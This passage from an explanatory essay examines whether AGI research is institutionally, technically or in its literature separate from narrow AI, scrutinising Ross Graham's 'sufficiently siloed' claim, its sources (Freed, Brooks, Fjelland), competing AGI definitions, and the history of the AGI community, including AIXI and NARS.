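# Is AGI research separate enough from narrow AI for AGI ethics to be debated on its own?

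## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine with roughly human or greater ability across most intellectual tasks. Philosophers, computer scientists and others have long written about the ethics of building, governing and living with such a machine, a subject called AGI ethics. Other authors write about the moral problems of AI already in use, such as bias, privacy and accountability. Scholars disagree about whether these are two subjects or one, and part of the disagreement is about how AI research is organised.

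Ross Graham raised the question in a study of academic writing on AGI ethics that appeared online in 2021 and in print in 2022. Graham wanted to treat that writing as a debate with its own subject. But AGI did not yet exist, so the people who wrote about it borrowed examples and trends from the AI of their day, and a reader might suspect that they were really arguing about AI in general. Graham answered, citing other scholars, that AGI research is "sufficiently siloed" from the rest of AI for the overlap to matter little, which would mean that the ethical debate about AGI is about AGI alone.

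The word "sufficiently" makes Graham's claim weaker than a claim that the two kinds of research have nothing in common. Graham acknowledged that some scholars reject even this weaker claim. A single shared laboratory or algorithm would not refute it. The overlap would have to be large enough to change what the ethical debate is about, and the claim doesn't specify how much overlap that would take.

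### The terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It defines narrow AI as a model or system for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results, classifying species of animals or playing chess. A chess program may beat every human player but cannot write a letter about the game. Some authors call narrow AI "weak AI" or "artificial narrow intelligence" (ANI).

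Machine learning is a way of building AI systems, whether their abilities are narrow or broad. Instead of writing rules by hand, developers supply a large number of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs fit the examples. This is the dominant method in AI today for both narrow and broad systems. A program that sorts photographs by animal species is narrow and typically a product of machine learning, but a narrow system can also be built without training, as a pocket calculator is.

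The difference between narrow AI and machine learning matters here because Graham contrasted AGI research with mainstream machine learning research, while other authors contrasted it with narrow AI. A laboratory that tries to reach AGI through machine learning is not doing narrow AI, but its work is hardly separate from machine learning.

General-purpose AI, a term from law and official reports, falls between the chess program and a full AGI. It covers models and systems that can perform many kinds of task without being specialised for one, and it does not imply that any of them is an AGI. Bengio and colleagues, who write about general-purpose AI throughout, describe AGI as hypothetical. A good example of general-purpose AI is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) describes demonstrations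 in which Astra laid out printed circuit boards, turned three-dimensional models into game-like environments and put web applications online from a written request. A legal-software firm that tested Astra early praised its drafting. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 97.6% on one of the hardest sets of mathematics problems in use.

The edges of the category are less clear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which followed a meeting of more than 100 participants, treats self-driving cars as narrow systems and leaves them out. Many readers would also call AlphaFold 3 narrow, since it predicts the structure of biological molecules, but Bengio and colleagues count it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this kind to other tasks, such as finding where small molecules bind to a protein.

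General-purpose models are also used inside narrower products. The definition in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national rules, includes the use of such models as foundations for other AI systems. A customer-service chatbot may look like a narrow tool to customers but run on another company's general-purpose model.

Older papers often divide AI into only two categories. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations*, Hanssen and Nichele (2019) distinguish weak AI, which learns to solve a specific task, from AGI, which could learn and perform any intellectual task. They class all the AI of their day and of the near future as weak. GPT-6 Astra fits badly in either category. Anyone who tests Graham's claim in 2026 has to decide whether to count general-purpose models as narrow AI or as AGI, and that decision may affect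 the conclusion more than any later piece of evidence.

Much of the interest in treating AGI ethics separately comes from existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Graham found this risk at the centre of the writing on AGI ethics. A biased lending program, however unjust, does not pose a risk of that kind. But the definition of existential risk does not mention AGI, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that systems short of AGI on any definition could pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion.

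### Why the definition of AGI affects the answer

"Roughly human or greater ability across most intellectual tasks" doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. Sarma and colleagues, in a RAND report that language models drafted and the human authors checked, treat AGI as a family of related concepts. OpenAI, in its founding charter, refers to most economically valuable work. Some forecasters compare the machine with a typical member of a profession, others with the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Still others look for a system that can automate nearly all AI research.

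These differences are substantive. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires people to put the machines to work, was 2116.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition considered, only those based on performance supported the claim. It failed under definitions based on the profile of a system's mental abilities or on how efficiently it learns new skills, and it could not be settled under an economic definition without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on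 sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not hold for the models of 2026. Regardless of those verdicts, some of the best-known definitions measure different quantities, and more data about a system will not make them agree.

In the autumn of 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this model, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. ARC Prize, the foundation whose puzzle benchmark Astra had just topped, declined to call it AGI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick restricted the term to intellectual work that people can do on a computer, and judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost"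 there.

The definition of AGI directly affects whether AGI research counts as separate from narrow AI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that AGI arrived with the first large language models because a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended range of tasks. On this view, how well it does them is a separate question. If he is right, mainstream machine learning has been AGI research for years, and writing about bias in chatbots is already AGI ethics, even if it isn't labelled that way.

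Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set a higher bar by requiring an AGI to match the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They score systems from 0 to 100% with tests adapted from human psychology, and gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. On this definition, AGI is the top of a scale that already includes ordinary commercial models, so improving a model's memory is work towards AGI, whatever the researchers call it.

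Joscha Bach, a veteran of the AGI field whom Musser also interviewed, expects a truly intelligent system to learn far more from far less material than today's models need. By that standard, a company that trains ever larger models on ever more text may not be pursuing AGI, which makes it easier to believe that AGI research is a distinct line of work. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) notes that some people use "AGI" to mean a machine that surpasses everybody. The ethical questions raised by such a machine seem far removed from those raised by a hiring tool.

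People who define AGI differently can agree on every fact about the laboratories and still disagree about whether AGI research is separate. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over AGI to people using different definitions without saying so. Official labels are not a reliable guide either. Infobae describes a United States order of September 2026 that tells federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for now.

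### Three senses of "separate"

The word "separate" is also ambiguous. Two lines of research can be institutionally separate, meaning that they have different venues, employers, funders and people. One could look for this in conference programmes, job histories and grant records.

Two lines of research are technically separate when progress in one brings no progress in the other, regardless of who does or funds the work. The relevant evidence is whether techniques devised for one limited task later improved systems with much wider abilities.

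Finally, the literatures are separate in that people who write on the ethics of AGI and people who write on the ethics of current systems rarely cite one another or write together.

Research can be separate in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a company might have one team training a large language model in the hope of reaching AGI, and another writing by hand the rules for a program that schedules delivery vans. The teams share a budget, but neither can use the other's advances, so their work is technically separate even though it happens within a single institution.

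Conversely, separate companies can use the same methods. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek each have their own models, but Bengio and colleagues report that most leading general-purpose models share one basic design, the transformer. A transformer is a neural network (a system of connected processing units) with a mechanism for picking out the parts of its input that matter most. If one company found a better way to train transformers and published it, its rivals could use it too.

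Writing on AI ethics can split even when the research it covers does not. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm as well as the dangers of the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues dropped those topics from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, but they were still studying general-purpose AI. If enough authors made the same choice and stopped reading one another, the same technology would have two separate ethics literatures.

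Graham's word "siloed" could describe any of these situations, and evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for another. For instance, a list of AGI conferences shows that the field has its own venues, but not whether the papers presented there depend on methods from elsewhere, let alone what ethicists read.

### The argument in steps

Graham put most of the argument into a single sentence. Written out, it has three steps:

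1. AGI research is separate from narrow AI.
2. So writing on AGI ethics is about AGI specifically.
3. So that writing may be studied and judged on its own.

Each claim can be false even if the others are true. The first claim is factual, and it may be true of institutions but not of methods, or the reverse. The answer may also vary by field, since AGI research could be far from research on self-driving cars but very close to research on chatbots.

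Even if AGI research is separate from narrow AI research, the ethical writing may not be, because ethicists need not divide the field as engineers do. A paper with "AGI" in its title could draw every example from a face-recognition system. Ethical writing can also have a separate subject when the research behind it is shared. Nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs rest on much the same physics, and the people who built one often knew a great deal about the other, but a book on the ethics of nuclear deterrence is clearly about weapons.

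If writing on AGI ethics is indeed about AGI, whether it can stand alone still depends on what one wants to do with it. The phrase "studied and judged" covers two different tasks. To study a literature, as Graham did, a scholar needs a workable rule for choosing texts, and "texts about the ethics of AGI" may serve even if those texts rely heavily on others. Judging a literature requires more than such a rule. For example, the argument that the makers of an AGI should answer for whatever it does rests on premises about responsibility. Other authors may have developed the same premises, or found flaws in them, while writing about systems now in use, and a critic who read only the AGI literature would miss that work.

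Hanssen and Nichele had a different reason, unrelated to silos, for wanting to separate the debate about AGI from reflection on weak AI. They thought that speculation and hype about AGI drew attention away from systems already in use and threatened the public standing of ordinary AI research. Someone could accept all of that and still believe that AGI and narrow AI are a single research enterprise. Because the argument is about how to divide attention, it could justify holding two debates, but it leaves open whether either debate can do without the other's evidence.

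## The claim that AGI research is siloed, and its sources

Graham writes, in a single sentence, that scholars suggest AGI research and development is "sufficiently siloed from AI writ large" for the debate to remain about AGI specifically. He cites a 2020 conference paper by Freed and a 2017 MIT Technology Review article by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He then notes that some people contest this position and gives one example, Fjelland's *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020).

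Graham needed the claim because he was looking for differences in how two groups of authors thought about AGI, one technical and the other from philosophy and neighbouring disciplines. An engineer who wants experts to govern AGI might want experts to govern any powerful software. A difference between the groups would then reflect their attitudes to AI, or to technology in general, but Graham would have reported it as a finding about AGI. Readers have less reason to suspect this if AGI research is siloed.

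Graham's phrase "scholars suggest" covers two claims, that AGI research is siloed and that this has a consequence for the ethical debate. A source could support the first without addressing the second. Earlier in the paper, Graham cites the same work by Freed for a weaker claim, that the pursuit of general intelligence has branched off from machine learning into a "somewhat distinct research program". Such a programme could still borrow most of its methods from neighbouring fields.

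### Conferences and people

In *AGI Needs the Humanities*, Freed urges AGI researchers to look for ideas in theatre, literature, music and the theory of interpretation. Nearly all of the paper's support for the claim that AGI research is siloed is in its opening paragraph. Freed writes that AI as commonly practised no longer even aspires to human-level intelligence, and that the people who still pursue it "have largely been confined to conferences about AGI". According to Freed, general AI has become a subfield because particular machine-learning techniques have been very successful and general AI seems embarrassingly stuck.

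This claim is about institutional separation, and it is Graham's best support. Freed was well placed to make it, since the paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2020 AGI conference. But Freed gives no data, such as attendance figures or career histories, and does not check whether people who spoke at AGI conferences also published elsewhere. Freed then cites the prominent researchers Marvin Minsky, Geoffrey Hinton and Brooks, but for a different point, that AI has in some sense been "brain dead" since at least the 1970s.

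The rest of the paper doesn't sharply separate AGI from AI. Freed says that AGI researchers need to be more daring than people who pursue the next incremental step in AI, which is consistent with a difference in ambition. But Freed's main complaint, that researchers treat every problem in terms of well-defined objects and logical rules, is about AI as a whole. For work on imagination, Freed cites a paper from the 2018 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a mainstream AI meeting. A single citation is little evidence, but it shows an AGI researcher reading work from outside the AGI conferences.

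Other parts of AI also have their own conferences. In a 2018 post on his website, *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Brooks recalls that at least twenty or thirty groups split off from the mainstream over the years. They often set up their own journals and conferences so that reviewers would know the history of the problem. Brooks belonged to two such groups. Computer vision was a much larger one, with thousands of researchers and at least four major conferences a year. Few people would infer that computer vision is siloed from AI, or that its ethics is a separate subject.

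Brooks also gives some of the numbers that Freed leaves out. By his count, the AGI community's journal had published 47 papers in about ten years, and its annual conference accepted about 20 papers a year. A single computer-vision journal, one of half a dozen, had published 2,080 articles since 1987. The AGI community was therefore small, but it could still have depended heavily on the larger field.

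These counts also cover only the groups that had put "AGI" in the names of their venues. A reader pointed out in a comment under Brooks's post that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, used the term for his own research, and that OpenAI's stated mission was safe AGI. So two years before Freed's paper, some of the people who aimed at AGI were running well-funded companies and were not "confined to conferences".

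### A quotation with one word changed

Freed's quotation of Brooks changes the word that matters most to Graham's argument. Brooks wrote in MIT Technology Review that "modern-day AGI research is not doing well at all" either on being general or on supporting an independent entity with an ongoing existence. Freed prints "[AI] research" instead. The square brackets mark a change, but readers can't tell from them that the original word was "AGI".

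The change does not look like a slip, because Freed refers back to the passage twice, both times as a complaint by Brooks about AI. Brooks was criticising AGI research, but in Freed's version he criticises the whole field of AI. This is hard to reconcile with the opening of Freed's own paper. If mainstream AI has given up on general intelligence, its failure to be general doesn't show that it is stuck.

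Freed may have thought the substitution harmless because Brooks goes on to say that AGI research is mostly stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense that AI has had for at least 50 years. But the substitution is harmless only if AGI research and AI research are close enough for one to stand in for the other, and Graham cites Freed's paper to show that they are not.

The quotation also makes Graham's two sources less independent than they look. Freed's explanation that general AI is stuck rests at least partly on Brooks, though the remark about conferences does not. A reader who sees both names in Graham's sentence may think that two scholars examined how AGI relates to AI and reached the same view.

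### Different aims, shared motives

Graham cited Brooks's magazine article, a shortened version of an essay on Brooks's website. The article leaves out a passage with the sentence that would help Graham most, in which Brooks (2017) describes AGI research as "an attempt to distinguish a thinking entity" from current AI technology such as machine learning. In the same passage, Brooks adds that AI's recent successes look nothing like the autonomous agents that AGI research hopes to build. Brooks thinks people who count current AI as an instance of AGI make current AI seem more advanced than it is.

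The magazine version does describe a wide gap in ability. According to Brooks, a program that correctly labels a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park has no concept of a person and cannot answer whether a person can eat a Frisbee. He wrote in 2017 that machine learning needed special-purpose code, specially prepared data and a custom learning structure for each new kind of problem. General-purpose models do not need a custom structure for each task, so this part of his description no longer fits much of mainstream AI.

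Even in 2017, a gap in ability did not show that AGI research was siloed, because the same people can build modest systems while hoping for much greater ones. Brooks was one of them. In both versions of the essay, he says that AGI has always been his motivation for working in robotics and AI. He had also directed the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT and helped found the robot maker iRobot, so he was not an outsider confined to AGI conferences.

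Brooks's later posts make the same point about the whole field. In the 2018 post on the origins of AI, he writes that all AI researchers were ultimately interested in full human intelligence, however narrow their results might seem. *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, a follow-up from that year, says "most" instead of "all". It adds that a few small groups had recently taken the name AGI to set themselves apart, each claiming that it alone was interested in human-level intelligence. So Brooks accepts that some researchers had taken a separate name, but he denies that their goal was different.

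The follow-up also lists four main approaches to general AI since the 1950s:

- symbolic AI, in which programs reason with symbols and explicit relationships between them
- neural networks
- traditional robotics
- behaviour-based robotics, which Brooks dates to his own work in 1985

Two entries on this list fit poorly with the idea that AGI research is siloed. Neural networks underlie deep learning, which had come to dominate machine learning, the research that AGI is supposed to stand apart from. Brooks says that behaviour-based robotics led to more than 20 million robots in people's homes, and that a technique descended from it runs in two thirds of the world's video games. He invented the approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but if his account is even roughly right, something he classes as an attempt at general AI ended up in household robots and video games.

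Brooks and Freed therefore disagree about what mainstream researchers want, though Graham cites them side by side as if they agreed. They may be describing different things, since Freed writes about common practice in 2020 and Brooks mostly about what drew people into the field over its first sixty years. A student could enter AI hoping to build a thinking machine and then spend a career detecting edges in photographs. Neither author reports having surveyed researchers, so the disagreement can't be settled from their texts.

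Another argument in the MIT Technology Review article counts against Graham's conclusion about ethics. Brooks argues that superintelligent machines will not take people by surprise. He expects less intelligent and less belligerent machines to exist long before any that want to get rid of humanity, and he expects people to change both the machines and the world around them as they gain experience. Brooks may be wrong, but if he is right, anyone who writes about the ethics of AGI has good reason to study the machines that come before it, and it is harder to treat the debate as one about AGI alone.

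### The source cited against the silo

Graham names Fjelland as someone who contests the position. Yet near the start of his article, Fjelland writes, "Advances in ANI are not advances in AGI," using ANI to mean narrow AI. Graham allowed for some overlap between AGI and the rest of AI, but Fjelland's statement of technical separation rules out any overlap in progress.

Fjelland argues that no one can build an AGI, because computers have no body, childhood or culture and so are not "in the world" as people are. He concludes that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's old arguments against general AI are still valid. He does not discuss where AGI researchers publish, who employs them or whether they talk to other AI researchers.

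Parts of the article do sit badly with a silo, even though Fjelland does not use them to argue against one. He names three achievements that made AGI seem close:

- Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997
- Watson, also from IBM, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011
- AlphaGo, from DeepMind, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016

Fjelland regards Deep Blue as clearly narrow AI and finds that the other two fell short of expectations outside their games. He says the newest hopes for AGI rest on deep learning and statistical analysis of very large data sets. Large companies or mainstream researchers did all of this work. If Fjelland is right about where the hopes came from, the expectation of AGI grew out of ordinary AI, and Freed's small conference community contributed little to it.

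He also argues that the belief in AGI does harm now. He thinks people who overestimate machines and underestimate human skill will often replace something that works well with something inferior. His main example is IBM's attempt, after the quiz show, to turn Watson into a medical "super-doctor" that would diagnose better than any human. Several projects closed or failed, leaving assistants for routine tasks. Fjelland suggests that overestimating AI and underestimating people explains at least part of this failure.

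The evidence for that explanation is thin. He does not show that anyone at IBM, or at any hospital that worked with the company, expected AGI, and he acknowledges that commercial interests also contribute to exaggerated promises. But the kind of harm he describes is plausible. A hospital might buy a poor diagnostic program because its managers believe that machines will soon outthink doctors. A narrow system would then harm patients, partly because of a belief about AGI. An ethicist would have to examine both the program and the belief to explain the harm, so the case belongs to both AGI ethics and the ethics of current systems.

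If Graham had this part of the article in mind, Fjelland disputes the ethical conclusion but not the claim that AGI research is separate. Graham does not explain the citation, and may equally have meant that a debate about AGI has no real subject if AGI is impossible. That would be a serious objection to AGI ethics, but not to the claim that AGI research is separate.

### What Graham says elsewhere

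Some of the clearest evidence against the claim that AGI research is siloed comes from Graham. In the introduction, he describes OpenAI and DeepMind as very large private companies that are "working on regular AI and AGI concurrently". He calls the project of creating AGI distinctive, but writes that AGI is "related to the wider world of AI development". He also expects debate about the ethics of either regular AI or AGI to prompt debate about the ethics of the other, particularly in companies like these. By his own description, then, two of the best-known organisations pursuing AGI were not institutionally separate from the rest of AI, although this does not strictly contradict the word "sufficiently".

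Graham's concession that writers on AGI ethics extrapolate from current machine learning is a bigger problem for his argument. The more separate AGI research is, the less those extrapolations are worth. For example, an author might point to the unexplained errors of a face-recognition program and conclude that people will be unable to understand an AGI's decisions. The program is relevant evidence if AGI develops out of machine learning, but it may be irrelevant if AGI comes from a separate line of research with its own methods. In that case the debate would be about AGI, as Graham wants, but much of its evidence would be about current machine learning.

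Graham could reply that the separation is partial, and that machine learning is similar enough to AGI to be informative but different enough to be a separate subject. That position is reasonable, but it requires some account of which features of machine learning carry over to AGI, and neither Graham nor the sources he cites for the claim that AGI research is siloed provide one.

Elsewhere in the paper he cites better evidence, a survey that identified about 72 AGI projects around the world. He also notes that many such projects belong to private technology companies. Readers could use such a list to check who runs each project and what else the same organisation does, but he does not use the survey to support the claim that AGI research is siloed.

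The three sources show that by 2020 a small community was meeting under the name of AGI, and that some informed critics thought existing systems were very far from general intelligence. They do not show that AGI researchers had their own methods, or that most people who hoped to build AGI belonged to that community. None of the three discusses whether academic writing on AGI ethics has its own subject. Graham himself infers a self-contained ethical debate from a silo in research, but his sentence attributes the inference to other scholars.

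## How AGI research became a field with its own name and venues

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. General ability was then the aim of the whole field, so nobody needed a separate word for it. The community that Freed describes, with its own conferences and label, formed about fifty years later, and many of its members believed they were returning to the original project.

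### From thinking machines to specific tasks

Progress was much slower than the founders had hoped. In his online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026), Wang writes that mainstream AI moved towards special-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because researchers had recognised how hard the original problem was. Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, helped to build the AGI community, so this is an insider's account. But IBM, the company that built Deep Blue, gives a similar account in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, writing that human-like intelligence proved elusive for decades while machines improved at particular tasks such as chess, medical diagnosis and forecasting.

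Performance on specific tasks is also easier to measure. Two chess programs can play each other, and a hospital can compare a program's diagnoses with those of its doctors. A researcher whose program was meant to have general intelligence had no comparable result to show funders or reviewers.

Some of the founders objected to the change. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a 1996 talk published in revised form in 2007, McCarthy complained that slow progress and the demand for usable results had led many researchers to redefine AI, sometimes in ways that ruled out human-level intelligence. In 2003, Minsky said that AI had been brain-dead since the 1970s, a remark Freed repeats. Nils Nilsson, another pioneer, argued in *AI Magazine* in 2005 for general systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. He proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines could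 do acceptably. The AGI Society still lists this "employment test" among the proposed tests of general intelligence.

All three men were prominent in mainstream AI. Wang likewise writes that calls for general-purpose research reappeared both inside and outside mainstream AI between about 2004 and 2007. So researchers outside the community that later took the name AGI also wanted to return to human-level AI.

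### A name, a conference and a journal

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research, in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on future technology and its risks. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could work with general knowledge in any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The people who popularized the term did not know of his paper.

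Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this title too controversial, presumably because it implied that other AI was not real. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". At other times Goertzel has been unsure whether the suggestion came from Legg or from Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur who took part in the same email discussion.

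Goertzel saw two drawbacks in the existing term "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built a machine as good at chess as Deep Blue. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The word "general", by contrast, recalled the "g factor", psychologists' name for a general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

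The sources disagree about the dates. Goertzel puts Legg's suggestion in "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* puts it in 2001. Wang says work on the book also began in 2001. Goertzel says the book came out in 2005, Wang says 2006, and reference lists usually give 2007. Goertzel's 2005 is the least reliable of these, because the same post puts the second AGI conference in 2010, when the annual series, which began in 2008, would have been in its third year. The other two dates are compatible if the book came out late in 2006 with 2007 printed in it.

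Institutions soon followed. About 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006, the annual conference began in 2008, and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* followed in 2009. AGI Society's *Governance* (2023) shows that the society behind these venues was formed shortly before September 2011, when its first board took office. Goertzel chaired the society and the conference's steering committee, while Wang was vice chair of the society and chief editor of the journal. The journal is still running, and Journal of Artificial General Intelligence (2026) lists volume 16, issue 1, from May of that year.

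AGI research does have its own venues, but its institutional separation goes no further. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Panov and colleagues, 2020), the proceedings in which Freed's paper appeared, lists a programme committee with members from Carnegie Mellon University, New York University and the Australian National University. Five other members worked for SingularityNET, Goertzel's own organisation. Springer published the volume in the same series as its books on other kinds of AI. So a typical reviewer might teach in an ordinary computer science department and hold a grant for work other than AGI.

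### What the community built

According to Wang, AGI research differs from ordinary AI research in aiming for systems that work in many domains and combine many mental functions, such as learning, reasoning, perceiving and acting. Many projects therefore began with a cognitive architecture, a design for a whole mind that specifies how its memory, reasoning and other parts work together.

OpenCog, the project most closely associated with Goertzel, stores knowledge in a large network of linked items. Several methods, including logical inference and a form of simulated evolution that breeds programs, read from and write to this network. Its developers hope that one method can make progress where another is stuck.

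Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, instead uses a single kind of logic for everything. It is designed on the assumption that a mind never has enough knowledge or time, so it treats every belief as open to revision and records how much evidence the belief is based on. If NARS has data on four ravens, three of them black, it gives "ravens are black" a frequency of 3/4, the share of the ravens that were black. It also gives the belief a confidence, which in the usual setting is the number of cases divided by that number plus one, here 4/5. After 400 ravens, 300 of them black, the frequency would still be 3/4 but the confidence would be almost 1.

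AIXI, a theory of universal intelligence by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is much more abstract. It defines an ideal agent, in mathematics, without saying how to build one. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a number called a reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over a set number of future turns, and it chooses each action as follows:

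1. It considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment.
2. It discards every program that conflicts with what has happened so far.
3. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses count for more.
4. For every possible plan of action, it works out the total reward under each program, multiplies that reward by the program's weight and adds up the results.
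5. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest total, observes what happens and starts again.

For example, suppose only two programs remain, of 10 and 13 bits, and the agent has one turn left. The shorter program weighs eight times as much as the longer one. The left button earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct, and the right button earns 10 if the longer program is correct. A button earns nothing if its program is wrong. With the longer program's weight set to 1, the left button scores 8 × 1 = 8 and the right button scores 1 × 10 = 10. AIXI presses the right button, even though it treats the shorter program as eight times more likely.

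AIXI differs from ordinary machine learning systems of the same years, such as spam filters, because its definition doesn't refer to any particular task. The same five steps apply to email, chess or driving. Developers trained a spam filter on emails that people had marked as spam or not, and it could then only sort email.

Nobody can run AIXI. The second step alone is impossible in general, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever produce its next output. Hutter therefore also defined a version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Its computing time doubles with each extra bit of permitted length. At 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, it would have to consider roughly 10³⁰ programs.

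AIXI's parts were not unique to the AGI community, even though AIXI looks very different from a spam filter. The first three steps come from Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction, and the last two from standard decision theory. Reinforcement learning, a mainstream branch of machine learning, studies the same exchange of actions and rewards. Wang lists a dozen techniques that AGI projects use, including neural networks, heuristic search and logical reasoning, and notes that mainstream AI explores all of them. He maintains that using them in a general-purpose system leads to very different design decisions, which is plausible for NARS or AIXI. But different designs don't establish technical separation, because AGI research can still benefit when neighbouring fields improve the techniques they share.

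### Drawing the line from both sides

Sociologists call the way researchers mark off their field "boundary-work", a term Gieryn used in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). He treated the line between science and everything else as a practical problem for scientists, whereas philosophers had looked for a definition of science. He found that telling the public what is and isn't science helps scientists win authority and jobs, deny both to people they call pseudoscientists, and keep politicians out of their research.

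One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, a physicist in Victorian Britain who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall stressed that science was useful and based on observation when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Neither description was false, but each time he chose the features that set science apart from the rival he was discussing.

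Gieryn wrote about science and non-science, but his idea also fits AGI researchers and their critics, though they are mostly scientists. According to Wang, many AGI researchers regard AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added because work on specific problems had "co-opted" the old label. The AGI Society contrasts itself with "conventional AI research societies", which it associates with immediate applications. This contrast presents a small group as the founders' heir and the larger field as doing humbler work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the motive more sympathetically in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, saying the term became popular among researchers frustrated by the narrowing of their field.

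In AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026), Goertzel says that "serious AGI researchers" understand that making large language models larger will not produce full human-level AGI. Before these models became successful, the contrast was with people who did not aim at general intelligence, whereas Goertzel is contrasting AGI researchers with people who say they do, but by a method he thinks insufficient. Wang draws the field's boundary differently. He complains that many people equate AGI with language models, yet his list of representative AGI projects includes ChatGPT, one of the best-known products of mainstream machine learning. He leaves out Watson and AlphaGo because they were not clearly aimed at AGI.

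Mainstream researchers kept their distance too. *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* (2024), a short history of the term, cites Legg's memory of the period around 2007 from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, recalled that colleagues thought anyone who talked about general AI was eccentric at best, and deluded and unscientific at worst. Calling such people unscientific is the kind of exclusion Gieryn had in mind. Legg was one of the people dismissed, and his memory may exaggerate, but other evidence supports it. When Wang and Goertzel introduced the papers from the 2006 workshop, they felt obliged to answer the objections that AGI was impossible, that it was "nothing but hype" and that existing AI already included it, which would mean it was not a separate field.

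More recently, some researchers have distanced themselves from the goal of AGI itself. In *Position*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) urge AI researchers to stop treating AGI as the goal that guides their field. They identify six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, including a false impression of consensus and encouragement for bad science. Some of the largest AI companies had adopted the goal by 2025, so the criticism applied well beyond one small conference. The critics also overlap with the AGI research community. Hananel Hazan, a co-author of the paper, is listed as a keynote speaker on the AGI Conference's page about its 2025 meeting, and he was on the programme again in 2026.

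Boundary-work affects how far Graham can rely on what researchers say about their own field. AGI researchers who describe their work as entirely separate, and mainstream researchers who dismiss it, both have something to gain from doing so. The boundary can still be real. Hoffman, a sociologist who observed neighbouring AI laboratories, found that the line between basic and applied science still mattered in daily work, although some scholars call it outdated. A distinction that people draw for professional reasons can also affect where they publish and whom they hire. But what researchers say about the boundary is better evidence of institutional separation than of technical separation.

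### The conferences of 2025 and 2026

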